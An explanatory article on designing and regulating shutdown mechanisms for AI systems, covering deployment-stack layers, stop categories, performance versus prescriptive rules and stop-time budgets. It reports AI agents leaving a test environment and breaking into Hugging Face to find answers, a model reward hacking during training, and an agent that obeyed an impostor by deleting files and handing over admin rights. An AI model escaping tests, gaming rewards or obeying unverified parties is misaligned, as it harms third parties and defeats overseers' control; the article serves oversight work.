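# How to specify shutdown mechanisms for AI systems, from chips to services

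## What has to stop when an AI system is shut down?

An AI shutdown mechanism is a combination of equipment, software and people that can stop a running AI system. Its popular name, "kill switch", comes from industrial machinery. In Peter Hall's *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI describes the original as one big switch that shuts off every machine in a factory. For AI, he calls the idea "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

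In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, they did so two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had left its test environment, reached the open internet and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company.

The factory comparison fails because an AI system is not one machine. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) defines three terms that people often use interchangeably. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An agent is an AI that makes plans and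 carries out multi-step tasks, for example by creating files or acting on websites, with little or no human oversight. Someone who wants to "turn off the AI" may mean any of the three, and different companies may have to shut them down.

### The deployment stack and its owners

An AI system runs on a set of layers called the deployment stack. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how regulators have stopped trains, chemical plants and now software, lists six places in the stack where someone could halt a running agent. A halt at any one of them leaves something running.

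The lowest layer is the chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. A chip maker designs them, and a cloud company or an AI developer buys them. A chip is "off" when it stops computing, which today happens mostly because someone cuts its power or stops sending it work. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank considers them too easy to circumvent, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Perez points out that existing export controls govern who may acquire chips but not their operation.

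The data centre houses the chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Its owner may be a cloud company, an AI developer or a landlord who rents space to either, and its electricity usually comes from a utility. A data centre is "off" when it has no power or no network connection. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that at a local level this is technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Shutting a data centre down from outside the building is harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connection. Cutting power may also corrupt the logs that investigators need afterwards.

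Cloud software divides the machines among many customers. A cloud operator such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft owns the control plane, the management software that starts, stops, moves and restarts computing jobs. Each customer gives the control plane instructions through an account. "Off" means that the jobs have ended and no instruction to run them remains. The operator can also suspend the customer's whole account, which stops everything else the customer runs there.

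The model server is the program that loads a trained model's weights and runs the model to produce outputs, a process called inference. The model's developer usually controls the server, often on rented machines. Once it is off, nobody who depends on it can get outputs from the model.

People and programs reach the model through an access interface, which can be a website, an app, or a programming interface that takes requests from other software. The developer and each cloud company may run separate interfaces. "Off" at this layer means that the interface rejects requests from some or all accounts, though the model can stay loaded and ready.

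Agent software sits above that. It sends the model a task, reads the output and carries out what the output specifies, using passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. The deployer, the business that puts the agent to work, typically controls this software, which often runs on a different firm's servers than the model does. Perez notes that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. That program is conventional software, so an operator can halt it whatever the model produces, for example by revoking a key or closing an account. The scope of a shutdown can vary even within this layer. Axios reports that a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account.

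The top layer consists of the applications that use the AI or receive its commands, such as the systems that handle a shop's orders, a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Their owners may have no contract with the model's developer. For them, "off" means the application accepts no more commands from the AI, and staff or other software take over the AI's work.

People who otherwise disagree about AI risk agree on this spread of ownership. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that no single actor controls the full stack.

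### Five meanings of "off"

The phrase "kill switch" runs together five different acts.

**Stopping training** ends the process that produces or changes the weights. Models already in service keep running. Perez cites two cases that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In February the company rolled back the training of a model after finding reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended), and in April it froze some of its training environments. A pause can also cover only part of a model's development. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had dangerous hacking skills, it paused the internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

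**Stopping inference** prevents new output, but it does not affect output that other programs have already received, which may include instructions.

**Cutting off users** means closing the access interface. The clearest real case is from 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available. The weights remained intact, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. It restored the model on its own services first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, because each was a separate access interface.

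**Stopping an agent's actions in the world** means breaking the link between its outputs and their effects. Cutting off one tool may not be enough, since the agent's program may retry, switch to another tool or take another route. The target of the actions can also break the link. In the July incident, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and nobody knew until OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

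**Destroying or locking the weights** prevents a restart. Locking them, for instance by encrypting the files and withholding the key, can be reversed, unlike destroying the last copy. Both methods work only on copies that the person giving the order can find. Destroying the weights also removes evidence and would conflict with at least one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Perez notes would require a developer to preserve the weights when it carries out an ordered stop.

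Casper and Mindermann's standard for agents is broader than any of the five. They want human operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and they assign reversal to whoever controls the environment in which the agent ran. Reversing an agent's actions is a separate task from stopping them and is often harder.

### Why ending one process may not end the system

A process is one running instance of a program. Large services run many identical instances, called replicas, so that customers notice nothing when one fails. The control plane keeps the number of replicas at a set target, so it starts a new one whenever one stops, whether it crashed or an operator stopped it deliberately. It will therefore undo an emergency shutdown unless an operator also lowers the target.

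Other work sits in queues, where a job submitted before the stop can begin after it. A stopped agent can also leave behind work it delegated to another agent, an action it scheduled for later, or a program it launched that keeps running independently, according to *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a study of how to test AI agents without causing harm. Saved instructions, shared memory or altered settings may affect other programs long after the original run has ended.

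Lu's most awkward example is a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent cuts off the signal and so starts the task. An operator therefore has to disable the task before stopping the agent, which requires a record of the task. Lu warns that where such records are incomplete, a shutdown may also have to interrupt unrelated work. Lu is writing about test environments, where one organisation holds most of the records, whereas in a commercial deployment they are spread across several firms. Casper and Mindermann leave to future research how to retire agents in an orderly way, including how to end sub-agents and background tasks.

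Perez observes that no halt at any layer undoes commands the agent has already issued, and lists messages sent, payments made, orders placed and database entries changed. Some of these actions are complete, but others will have further effects. A supplier who received an order at noon will still ship the goods on Thursday, even if the agent has since been shut down.

Copies held by other people are the hardest to shut down. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system is "relatively technically straightforward" if it runs only in data centres, but much more difficult once it has spread to personal computers. Vermeer thinks a local cut-off is trivial but calls a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point explains in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI runs on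 phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and one would have to find all of it first.

### Capability, trigger and authority

Shutdown capability is the tested ability to bring a defined AI system to a defined stopped state. It is separate from the trigger, which is the condition or order that starts the shutdown, and from authority, which is the right to give that order. Perez separates the same three and adds a fourth, standing, which means whose knowledge counts in the decision.

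In the Anthropic episode, the capability, the authority and the trigger had separate sources. Anthropic had the capability, since it could close its own interfaces. The authority came from export-control law, which was not written for this purpose. The two sides disagreed about the trigger, a reported method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied with the order but argued that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find as well. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that this order had not followed.

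People may be technically able to shut down an AI system but lack the authority to do it in time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI system's electricity quickly, although engineers know how to cut it. The opposite happens in ordinary businesses. A company has the right to stop its own agents, but in a survey by the software firm Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The figure is rough because it relies on what 459 security and compliance professionals said about their employers.

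Perez examined what was missing when harmful AI systems were not stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 cases, of which Perez analyzed 1,213. In about 80 percent of these, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, legal authority was mostly what was missing for deepfakes, fraud and other informational or economic harms, while technical capability was mostly what was missing for physical harms and agents. Reported incidents are not a representative sample of AI use, and the coding was automatic, but the split is plausible. A platform can delete a deepfake if someone has the right to demand it, but a legal order cannot stop a robot that has no working stop mechanism.

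Authority to order a shutdown also needs to be checked at the moment someone uses it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges at the request of a stranger, who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. When one company's software runs inside another company, it may be unclear who has that authority; IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut the software down.

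### An invented example: two clouds and one outside copy

This example and its numbers are invented. A company has trained a model and uses it to run 1,000 agents that buy stock for small shops. 600 agents run in Cloud A and 400 in Cloud B, and each cloud has its own model servers. If the servers in one cloud fail, requests go automatically to the other. One business customer has licensed the weights and runs its own copy of the model and its own agents on machines in its building.

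One morning the company's safety team decides that the model must stop. An engineer ends a model-server process in Cloud A, but the control plane replaces it within moments, so she sets the target number of processes there to zero. The 600 agents in Cloud A begin sending their requests to Cloud B, and all 1,000 agents keep working, more slowly. After she does the same in Cloud B, the model produces nothing more for the company's agents. But the agents' programs are still running and still have the keys to the shops' accounts. Suppliers are already working on 300 orders, and a scheduled job will try to restart the model servers at two in the morning.

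| Order given | What ends | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Work on the next version of the model | All 1,000 agents and the customer's copy |
| Stop inference in both clouds | New output for the company's agents | Agent programs, the 300 orders and the customer's copy |
| Cut off users | Requests from the blocked accounts | Model servers, agents on accounts still open and the customer's copy |
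| Stop the agents' actions | New orders from the 1,000 agents | Model servers, the 300 orders and the customer's copy |
| Delete the weights stored in both clouds | Restarts from those files | Servers with the weights already in memory, any backups and the customer's copy |

The customer's copy appears in every row. Neither cloud operator hosts it, and the company has no connection to the machines it runs on. The licence might let the company demand a stop, but only the customer's staff can carry it out.

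## Should a shutdown rule name a device or a result?

A legislator who wants the company with two clouds to be able to stop its model could write the rule in two ways. A prescriptive requirement names the device, design or procedure, for example that every model server must have an off switch. A performance requirement states the result and leaves the means open, for example that the model must stop producing output within ten minutes of a stop order. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) traces regulation by result to the Code of Hammurabi, which required Babylonian builders to make the walls of a house solid.

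Their article summarises a workshop of US regulators and researchers, who saw the two types as ends of a spectrum. For example, a railway rule can require that plants beside the track do not become a fire hazard or block the view, or it can require that they stay at least three feet away. Both state a result, but an inspector can enforce the three-foot rule with a tape measure, while people can argue about what counts as a fire hazard.

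A required result can also be so narrow that it amounts to naming a device. The White House Office of Management and Budget has warned agencies not to call a rule a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to comply, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. The rule "The chip must stop computing when its authorisation expires" is written as a result, but in practice it requires a particular kind of chip.

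### A third option, and a test for choosing

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) adds a third type of rule, which governs how a firm plans. The firm must identify its hazards, write procedures to control them and usually keep records. The US Department of Agriculture adopted such a rule for meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant must find the points in its process where it can control contamination and set its own limits there. California's SB 1047, an AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have partly followed this approach by having developers design the details of their own safety protocols (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*, 2024).

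Coglianese and Lazer choose between the three by asking how alike the firms are and how cheaply government can measure the result.

| Type of rule | Suits cases where | Shutdown example |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable | Every model server has an off switch |
| Performance | Government can measure the result at low cost | The model produces no output ten minutes after the order |
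| Management-based | Firms differ and the result is hard to measure | The developer writes, tests and updates a shutdown plan |

AI companies divide the deployment stack among owners in different ways and often rebuild their systems, which counts against prescriptive rules. It is less clear whether the result of a shutdown can be measured. A drill is fairly easy to measure, because someone can give the order, start a clock and count what is still running. But nobody can measure in advance how a shutdown will go in a new kind of emergency. Coglianese and colleagues make the same distinction between smokestack emissions, which a monitor can read continuously, and nuclear accidents, where regulators have to rely on predictions.

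By this test, a performance requirement suits systems that a shutdown drill can reach, and a planning requirement suits the rest, such as copies of the weights on customers' own machines. A planning requirement alone would be weak. For example, Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required firms to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but not to follow them.

Coglianese and colleagues searched for a systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none. The case for naming either a device or a result therefore rests on theory and individual examples, of which machine safety is the closest to AI shutdown.

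### How machine safety specifies a stop

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops. It applies to almost any machine, whatever type of energy it uses. The main exceptions are hand-held machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Most of the general requirements specify results. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, without impairing protective ones such as fire suppression. It must hold, and block any start command, until a person deliberately resets it. The reset itself must not restart the machine. The stop must end dangerous movements without creating new hazards. The person at the button should not have to consider the consequences before pressing it.

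Much of this applies to AI. In the two-cloud example, the control plane replaced the model server moments after the engineer stopped it, so her first attempt would have failed the requirement that a stop hold until someone resets it. The requirement about consequences is harder to meet. An engineer who suspects that a stop will cut off a hospital's records system will hesitate, so the hospital needs a fallback before the emergency begins.

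A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, and the designer chooses among them based on a risk assessment. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, reproduces the definitions. They concern power to the machine's actuators, which are the parts that produce motion, such as motors and hydraulic cylinders. The computer that directs the actuators can stay on.

An AI agent's closest equivalent to an actuator is its access to other systems, which depends on its passwords and digital keys. By that analogy, the categories would apply to the stock-buying agents as follows.

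| Stop category | On a machine | For a stock-buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The operator revokes the agent's keys at once, even in the middle of an order |
| 1 | The motors stop under control, then lose power | The agent finishes or cancels its current order, then loses its keys |
| 2 | The motors stop under control and keep power | The agent pauses and keeps its keys |

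*Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, lists only stop categories 0 and 1 as acceptable in an emergency. Both end with the machine's power cut, so a pause button that leaves an agent's keys valid would not qualify as an emergency stop.

Category 1 depends on the controller behaving properly while the machine slows down. This weakness matters more for AI than for a press or a conveyor, because an agent that is itself the cause of the emergency may not wind down its work as instructed. Motor drives partly solve this problem. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* lists two functions that correspond to category 1. One monitors how the motor slows, and the other cuts the power after a set time. An operator could likewise give an agent thirty seconds to finish and then revoke its keys, whether or not it has finished.

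The categories also still applied when the hardware changed. A switch can cut power to a motor, or the electronics in the motor drive can stop supplying the energy that turns it. The second method is called safe torque off, and SEW-EURODRIVE classes it as category 0. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2016) added requirements for safe torque off without needing a fourth category.

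Even so, the machine standards prescribe some hardware. ISO (2006) made mechanical latching compulsory, so the button stays in once pressed. The button must be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no text or symbols, according to clauses quoted by the switch maker IDEC. Fixing the colour makes sense because a worker who has never used the machine may have a split second to find the button, and can do so only if all such buttons look alike. For the circuit behind the button, the standards set a minimum reliability rating, as the safety consultants Bumpus and O'Donovan explain, so the designer can choose how to build it.

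### What a device clause misses

A device can look like an emergency stop without reliably working as one. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) describes the flap stop, which some manufacturers fit to small machines such as bench drills. It is a yellow flap with a red mushroom-shaped button, mounted over the ordinary start and stop buttons. Pushing the red button presses the flap against the stop button underneath. If someone props the flap open, the red button does nothing. The guidance concludes that a flap stop cannot serve as an emergency stop because it may not be available at all times.

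An inspector can see a flap, but on a software dashboard, a button that ends one process looks the same as a button that stops the whole service. The engineer in the two-cloud example used a real off switch on a real model server, and all 1,000 agents kept working. Several participants in the workshop summarised by Coglianese and colleagues said that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf", because nobody may know how well the required design performs.

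No single device could shut down the whole deployment stack, because a halt at any one layer leaves something running. Legislators could name a device for each layer, but they would then be regulating the design of cloud services in detail and would have to revise the law whenever that design changed. ISO published its emergency-stop standard in 1996 and revised it in 2006 and 2015. That pace suits machines such as drills and conveyor belts, but Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer who advises companies on AI, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that AI is evolving much faster than legislation can. She adds that a company can no longer simply unplug its AI systems, because they do not run on its own premises.

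A firm that must install a particular device also has little reason to look for a cheaper or better one, as Coglianese and Lazer point out. This could be a serious problem for AI, because engineers are still working out which shutdown methods work.

### What a device clause does well

Despite these problems, regulators keep writing device clauses because they are easier to check and leave less to argue about. An inspector can confirm in a minute that a machine has a red button. Judging whether a whole facility performs safely takes more skill, and Coglianese and colleagues report that inspectors used to hardware checklists find the change to this kind of judgment difficult. Companies can also dislike rules that require a vaguely defined result, because an official has more freedom to decide afterwards that they broke the rule.

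A prescriptive rule, which names a device, can also cost less to follow. A large company can pay engineers to find the cheapest way to reach a result, while a small one may prefer to be told what to buy. Regulators and trade associations often help small firms by publishing non-binding codes of practice, but firms and inspectors may come to treat a code as compulsory, which makes it a prescriptive rule in practice.

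This argument is weaker for the largest AI developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology it covers, according to TechTarget, and they can afford to work out how to achieve a required result. The argument is stronger for a shop with one ordering agent, because the owner cannot test a model server in someone else's cloud but could follow a rule to buy only agent software with a certified stop function.

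Some workshop participants thought prescriptive rules might be preferable where failure would be very harmful and existing technology is known to work. Emergency buttons meet both conditions, but AI shutdown meets only the first, because most of its methods have no comparable record of working. If one of them builds such a record, the case for requiring it by name will be stronger.

### How firms can meet a result and defeat its purpose

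The most serious objection to performance requirements is that a firm can pass the test without doing what the rule was for. Volkswagen did this for nearly seven years. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, explain that its diesel cars met US pollution limits in the laboratory but switched to a different mode on the road, where they emitted more than 40 times the limit. The rule set a clear numerical limit, and the regulator measured emissions against it, but in conditions that the car could detect.

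Makers of heavy truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s. They programmed the engines to meet the limits at the speeds and loads of the official test and to save fuel on the open road. Coglianese and Nash put the excess emissions at over a million tons of nitrogen oxides and cite an estimate that they may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading manufacturers in 1998, so it had ample warning of what Volkswagen would later do. The law already prohibited "defeat devices", as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* notes, but that ban was not enough either.

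An AI developer could cheat on a shutdown drill without secret software. If it knew the date, it could reduce the number of replicas beforehand, empty the queues and have its best engineers standing by. It could also define the system narrowly to exclude a second cloud account or a subcontracted agent. The drill would then record an excellent stop time, but for a different setup from the one in actual use.

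New Zealand's leaky buildings failed in a different way, after the country replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code to encourage innovation. The code took effect in 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, this led builders to take up a Mediterranean style of house without eaves, often with no drainage gap behind the outer cladding and, from 1995, often with untreated timber frames. Wind drove rain into cracks and joints, the water could not get out, and the frames rotted. The accountancy firm PwC estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices.

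People disagree about why the houses leaked. The Regulatory Review's article on regulatory performance says the building code required durability and stability but omitted a necessary result, resistance to rain. The trade magazine Building Today replies that not one leaky building complied with the code, which would put the blame on the people who designed, built and approved the houses. Building Today's account seems more likely, because the code did have a section on exterior cladding and moisture. A shutdown rule could likewise omit a result that matters, such as agents no longer holding their keys, or it could state the right result while officials who check designs only on paper approve ones that would fail in use.

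Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, add that no single decision caused the damage. The industry adopted the new style and the untreated timber separately, for different reasons, and each change removed a defence against water. Few people considered the combination, and officials reacted slowly when the first houses leaked. An AI service can also lose its ability to stop gradually. One team adds automatic switching between clouds, another adds a queue, and a third lets agents delegate tasks. Each change is sensible, but a stop procedure that worked in January may fail by June, so a single test before launch is little evidence that the service can still be stopped later.

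The episode does not show that prescriptive rules would have been better overall, because the NZ$11.3 billion is only the repair bill and leaves out whatever New Zealand gained from freer building methods. According to Zuccollo and Hensen, Layton put the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values, which a productivity gain of 1.8 percent a year would have offset. Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the government's 2004 replacement for the rules as more conservative but still performance-based.

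A firm can also meet a stated result honestly and cause harm that the rule did not cover. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Cary Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives an example. US regulators required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults also struggled with the caps, so they left them off, which made poisoning more likely. A shutdown rule that measured only speed would risk a similar problem, because the fastest way to stop an agent may be to cut it off halfway through a payment, or to cut the power and lose the logs.

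### A result, a fixed test and a few required features

Regulators often deal with these problems by combining the two kinds of rule. Coglianese and colleagues cite US passenger trains. The Federal Railroad Administration requires each car to have parts designed to absorb crash energy, and it sets how much energy they must absorb in a crash test. The test identifies cars that have the required parts but whose parts do not work. ISO's emergency-stop standard similarly requires a red, latching button and specifies what must happen after someone presses it.

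The mixed form of an AI shutdown rule would state the required result and any harm that the shutdown must not cause. It would also specify how the tester measures the result, so that a company could not choose its own test conditions. Finally, it would require a small number of design features.

Fixing the method should not make the test predictable. US regulators now check truck engines in real use as well as on the test bench, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101*. California has also introduced a low-load test, because pollution controls can cool down and stop working properly when a truck idles or moves slowly. The equivalent for AI would be to fix what the tester counts and where the records come from, but keep the date secret and vary the conditions, for instance by running some drills at peak load and others while one cloud is down.

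The list of required features should be short, or the rule will become a device clause again. A feature belongs on the list if people who don't know the system need it to be the same everywhere, as with the red button, or if a drill is unlikely to reveal that it is missing. A stop control that works when the AI's own software has frozen is a good candidate, because the software will probably be working normally during the drill. The rule could also include an equivalency clause, which lets a company replace a required feature if it shows that its alternative performs as well. This would leave room for better designs, but the regulator would need enough expertise to judge the company's evidence.

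### Rewriting "install an off switch"

Suppose a bill contains the device clause "The developer shall install an off switch on every model server." A mixed version, with placeholder numbers, could read as follows.

> (1) From ten minutes after an authorised stop order, no copy of the model that the developer runs, on its own or rented machines, may produce output, and no agent that the developer runs may send a new command to another system. (2) The stop must hold until an authorised person lifts it, and lifting it must not by itself restart the model or any agent. (3) The stop must not erase records of what the agents did or disable safety functions in connected systems. (4) Twice a year, an independent tester must order a stop without warning the operating staff and measure the result from the records of the cloud operators and of the systems that receive the agents' commands. (5) The developer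 must maintain a stop control that works when the model and agent software do not respond, and a list of all licensed copies of the weights and the people who can stop them.

The company with two clouds would satisfy the device clause on the first day, because an engineer can end any of its model-server processes. Under the mixed version, it would fail paragraph 1 as soon as the agents in Cloud A began sending their requests to Cloud B. Stopping the servers in both clouds would fix that, but the company would then break paragraph 2 if the job scheduled for 2 a.m. restarted them. To pass, it would have to cancel or block the job.

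The customer's copy of the model falls outside paragraph 1 because the company does not run it. Under paragraph 5, officials would at least know whom to call. The 300 orders that suppliers are working on would not count against the company either, since the agents sent them before the stop. If the legislator wants the company to cancel those orders, the rule has to include cancellation as a separate result.

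## Which results should a shutdown requirement measure?

Besides cancelled orders, the sample rule leaves out the time people take to notice a problem and agree on what to do. Its ten-minute clock starts only when someone gives the stop order. In two well-documented failures, a share-trading system in 2012 and an AI test in 2026, most of the damage happened before then.

### Two systems that stopped late

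Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the broker, describes a software failure at the firm. In late July 2012, Knight's technicians installed new order-routing software on seven servers but missed an eighth, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old program no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so on 1 August it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it eventually lost more than $460 million on them.

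Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. But Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse by activating the old program there too. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before trading began, one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that named the old program. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

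The AI case is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it grew out of a test of the models' hacking skills, in which agents shared their discoveries and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. US Representative Greg Casar wrote in a letter to OpenAI that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated and about 700 of them took part in the attack (Casar 2026).

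OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had earlier chances to stop the test. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, staff took the affected service offline and repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, after another alert.

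### Eight results and their units

A fuller rule would cover eight results, each with something a tester can count or check. A further number is how often the mechanism may fail when someone needs it, which depends on how engineers build in backups.

| Result | Definition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The copies, jobs and agents that must stop | Number still running, including any missing from the developer's list |
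| Selectivity | The ability to stop one part and leave the rest running | Share of other activity interrupted |
| Stop time | The time from the trigger until the system has reached its required stopped state | Minutes or seconds |
| Residual activity | What the system or its earlier commands still do after the stop time | Number of actions, and hours until the last one ends |
| Safe state | The condition in which the stopped system and whatever depends on it do least harm | Pass or fail on each listed condition |
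| No restart without authorisation | The system stays stopped until an authorised person releases it | Number of unauthorised starts |
| Independence | The stop works without the cooperation of the system being stopped | Number of keys, accounts and machines through which the system could block the stop |
| Preservation of evidence | Investigators can reconstruct what the system did | Share of actions with a matching record |

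The sample clauses below use placeholder numbers.

### What to stop, and what to leave running

A shutdown can easily miss a copy of a model, as OpenAI's did. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down. Over the next few days, the company also stopped training and inference for models derived from the one it was investigating. On 29 July, it found one more checkpoint, a version of the weights saved during training, that was still handling a little traffic. A rule that covered only "the model" would have left it unclear whether the derived models and the checkpoint were included. Knight missed its eighth server in a similar way, because nobody had checked the installation against a full list of machines.

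> *Scope.* The requirement covers every copy of the model that the developer runs, every version derived from it, every agent that uses one, and every queued or scheduled job that could start one. The developer must list them all and update the list within 24 hours of a change. A running copy that is missing from the list counts as a failure.

Customers' copies would stay on a separate list, as in the earlier sample rule.

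European law has required something comparable of automated trading firms since 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges they use. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It needs this information to cancel only the orders of one faulty program rather than all its orders.

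The rule specifies the result a firm must achieve. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains that a firm does not need a single button that cancels everything. It can combine several switches and procedures, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders at once or any subset of them. One drawback of this freedom is that national supervisors have applied the wider rules on algorithmic trading differently. ESMA (2026) published a briefing to make their approaches more consistent on matters such as pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing.

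An AI rule could borrow the phrase "any or all" to require that a provider be able to cut off selected customers as well as all of them. Anthropic lacked the ability to cut off only selected customers in June 2026, when an order about foreign nationals led it to cut off every customer.

> *Selectivity.* One decision must be enough to stop any single agent, customer account, model version or cloud, or all of them. Stopping one part must interrupt no more than 1 percent of activity elsewhere.

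A selective stop is useful only if the people responding know which part is at fault. In the Hugging Face incident, agents working on separate tests passed discoveries to each other through a shared service. Stopping one agent would have left its discoveries available to the rest. The first stop should therefore cover the whole group when agents can communicate.

### The time budget

Stop time is the sum of five stages:

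**stop time = detection + decision + command + propagation + completion of running work**

Detection ends when a person or program notices the trigger condition. Decision ends when someone with authority orders the stop. Command is the time taken to issue the instruction, and propagation is the time taken for it to reach every machine. During completion, the agents finish or cancel their tasks. The total time for these five stages must be shorter than the time in which serious harm can occur.

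Suppose a fault makes the 1,000 stock-buying agents in the two-cloud example place the same orders again and again. Each agent takes two actions a minute, so together they take 2,000 a minute. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Actions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software notices the repeated orders | 2 | 4,000 |
| Decision | The safety team investigates and agrees to stop | 30 | 60,000 |
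| Command | An engineer issues the stop | 1 | 2,000 |
| Propagation | The stop reaches both clouds and every agent | 5 | 10,000 |
| Completion | Agents finish or cancel their current orders | 2 | 4,000 |
| Total | | 40 | 80,000 |

The total of 80,000 assumes that every agent works at full speed until the end. If all of them stopped the moment the engineer issued the command, the total would still be 66,000. Numbers of this size are realistic, since Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions" in the real intrusion.

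The human decision takes up three quarters of the time. Halving that time would prevent 30,000 actions, whereas halving the propagation time would prevent 5,000. The earlier sample rule excludes the decision time because its clock starts at the order. The company would therefore pass with a time of eight minutes, even though its agents had already taken 64,000 actions before the order.

Whether 40 minutes is too long depends on the harm. Suppose suppliers let a shop cancel an order free of charge for 20 minutes and then pack the goods. By minute 40, the shop can no longer cancel anything the agents ordered in the first 20 minutes, which is 40,000 orders if every action was a wrong order. With a stop time of ten minutes, the shop would still have ten minutes to cancel the earliest order.

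### Pausing first and reviewing afterwards

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a time limit for deciding whether to pause a model's activity. Its monitoring systems read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, and page researchers and security engineers when the model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the people paged are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

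This is a large improvement on Knight, where the orders continued for as long as staff were unsure what was wrong. At OpenAI, being unsure for half an hour now leads to a pause, but the agents can keep working during that time. The limit also covers only one of the five stages, because it starts when staff are paged and ends with the decision to pause.

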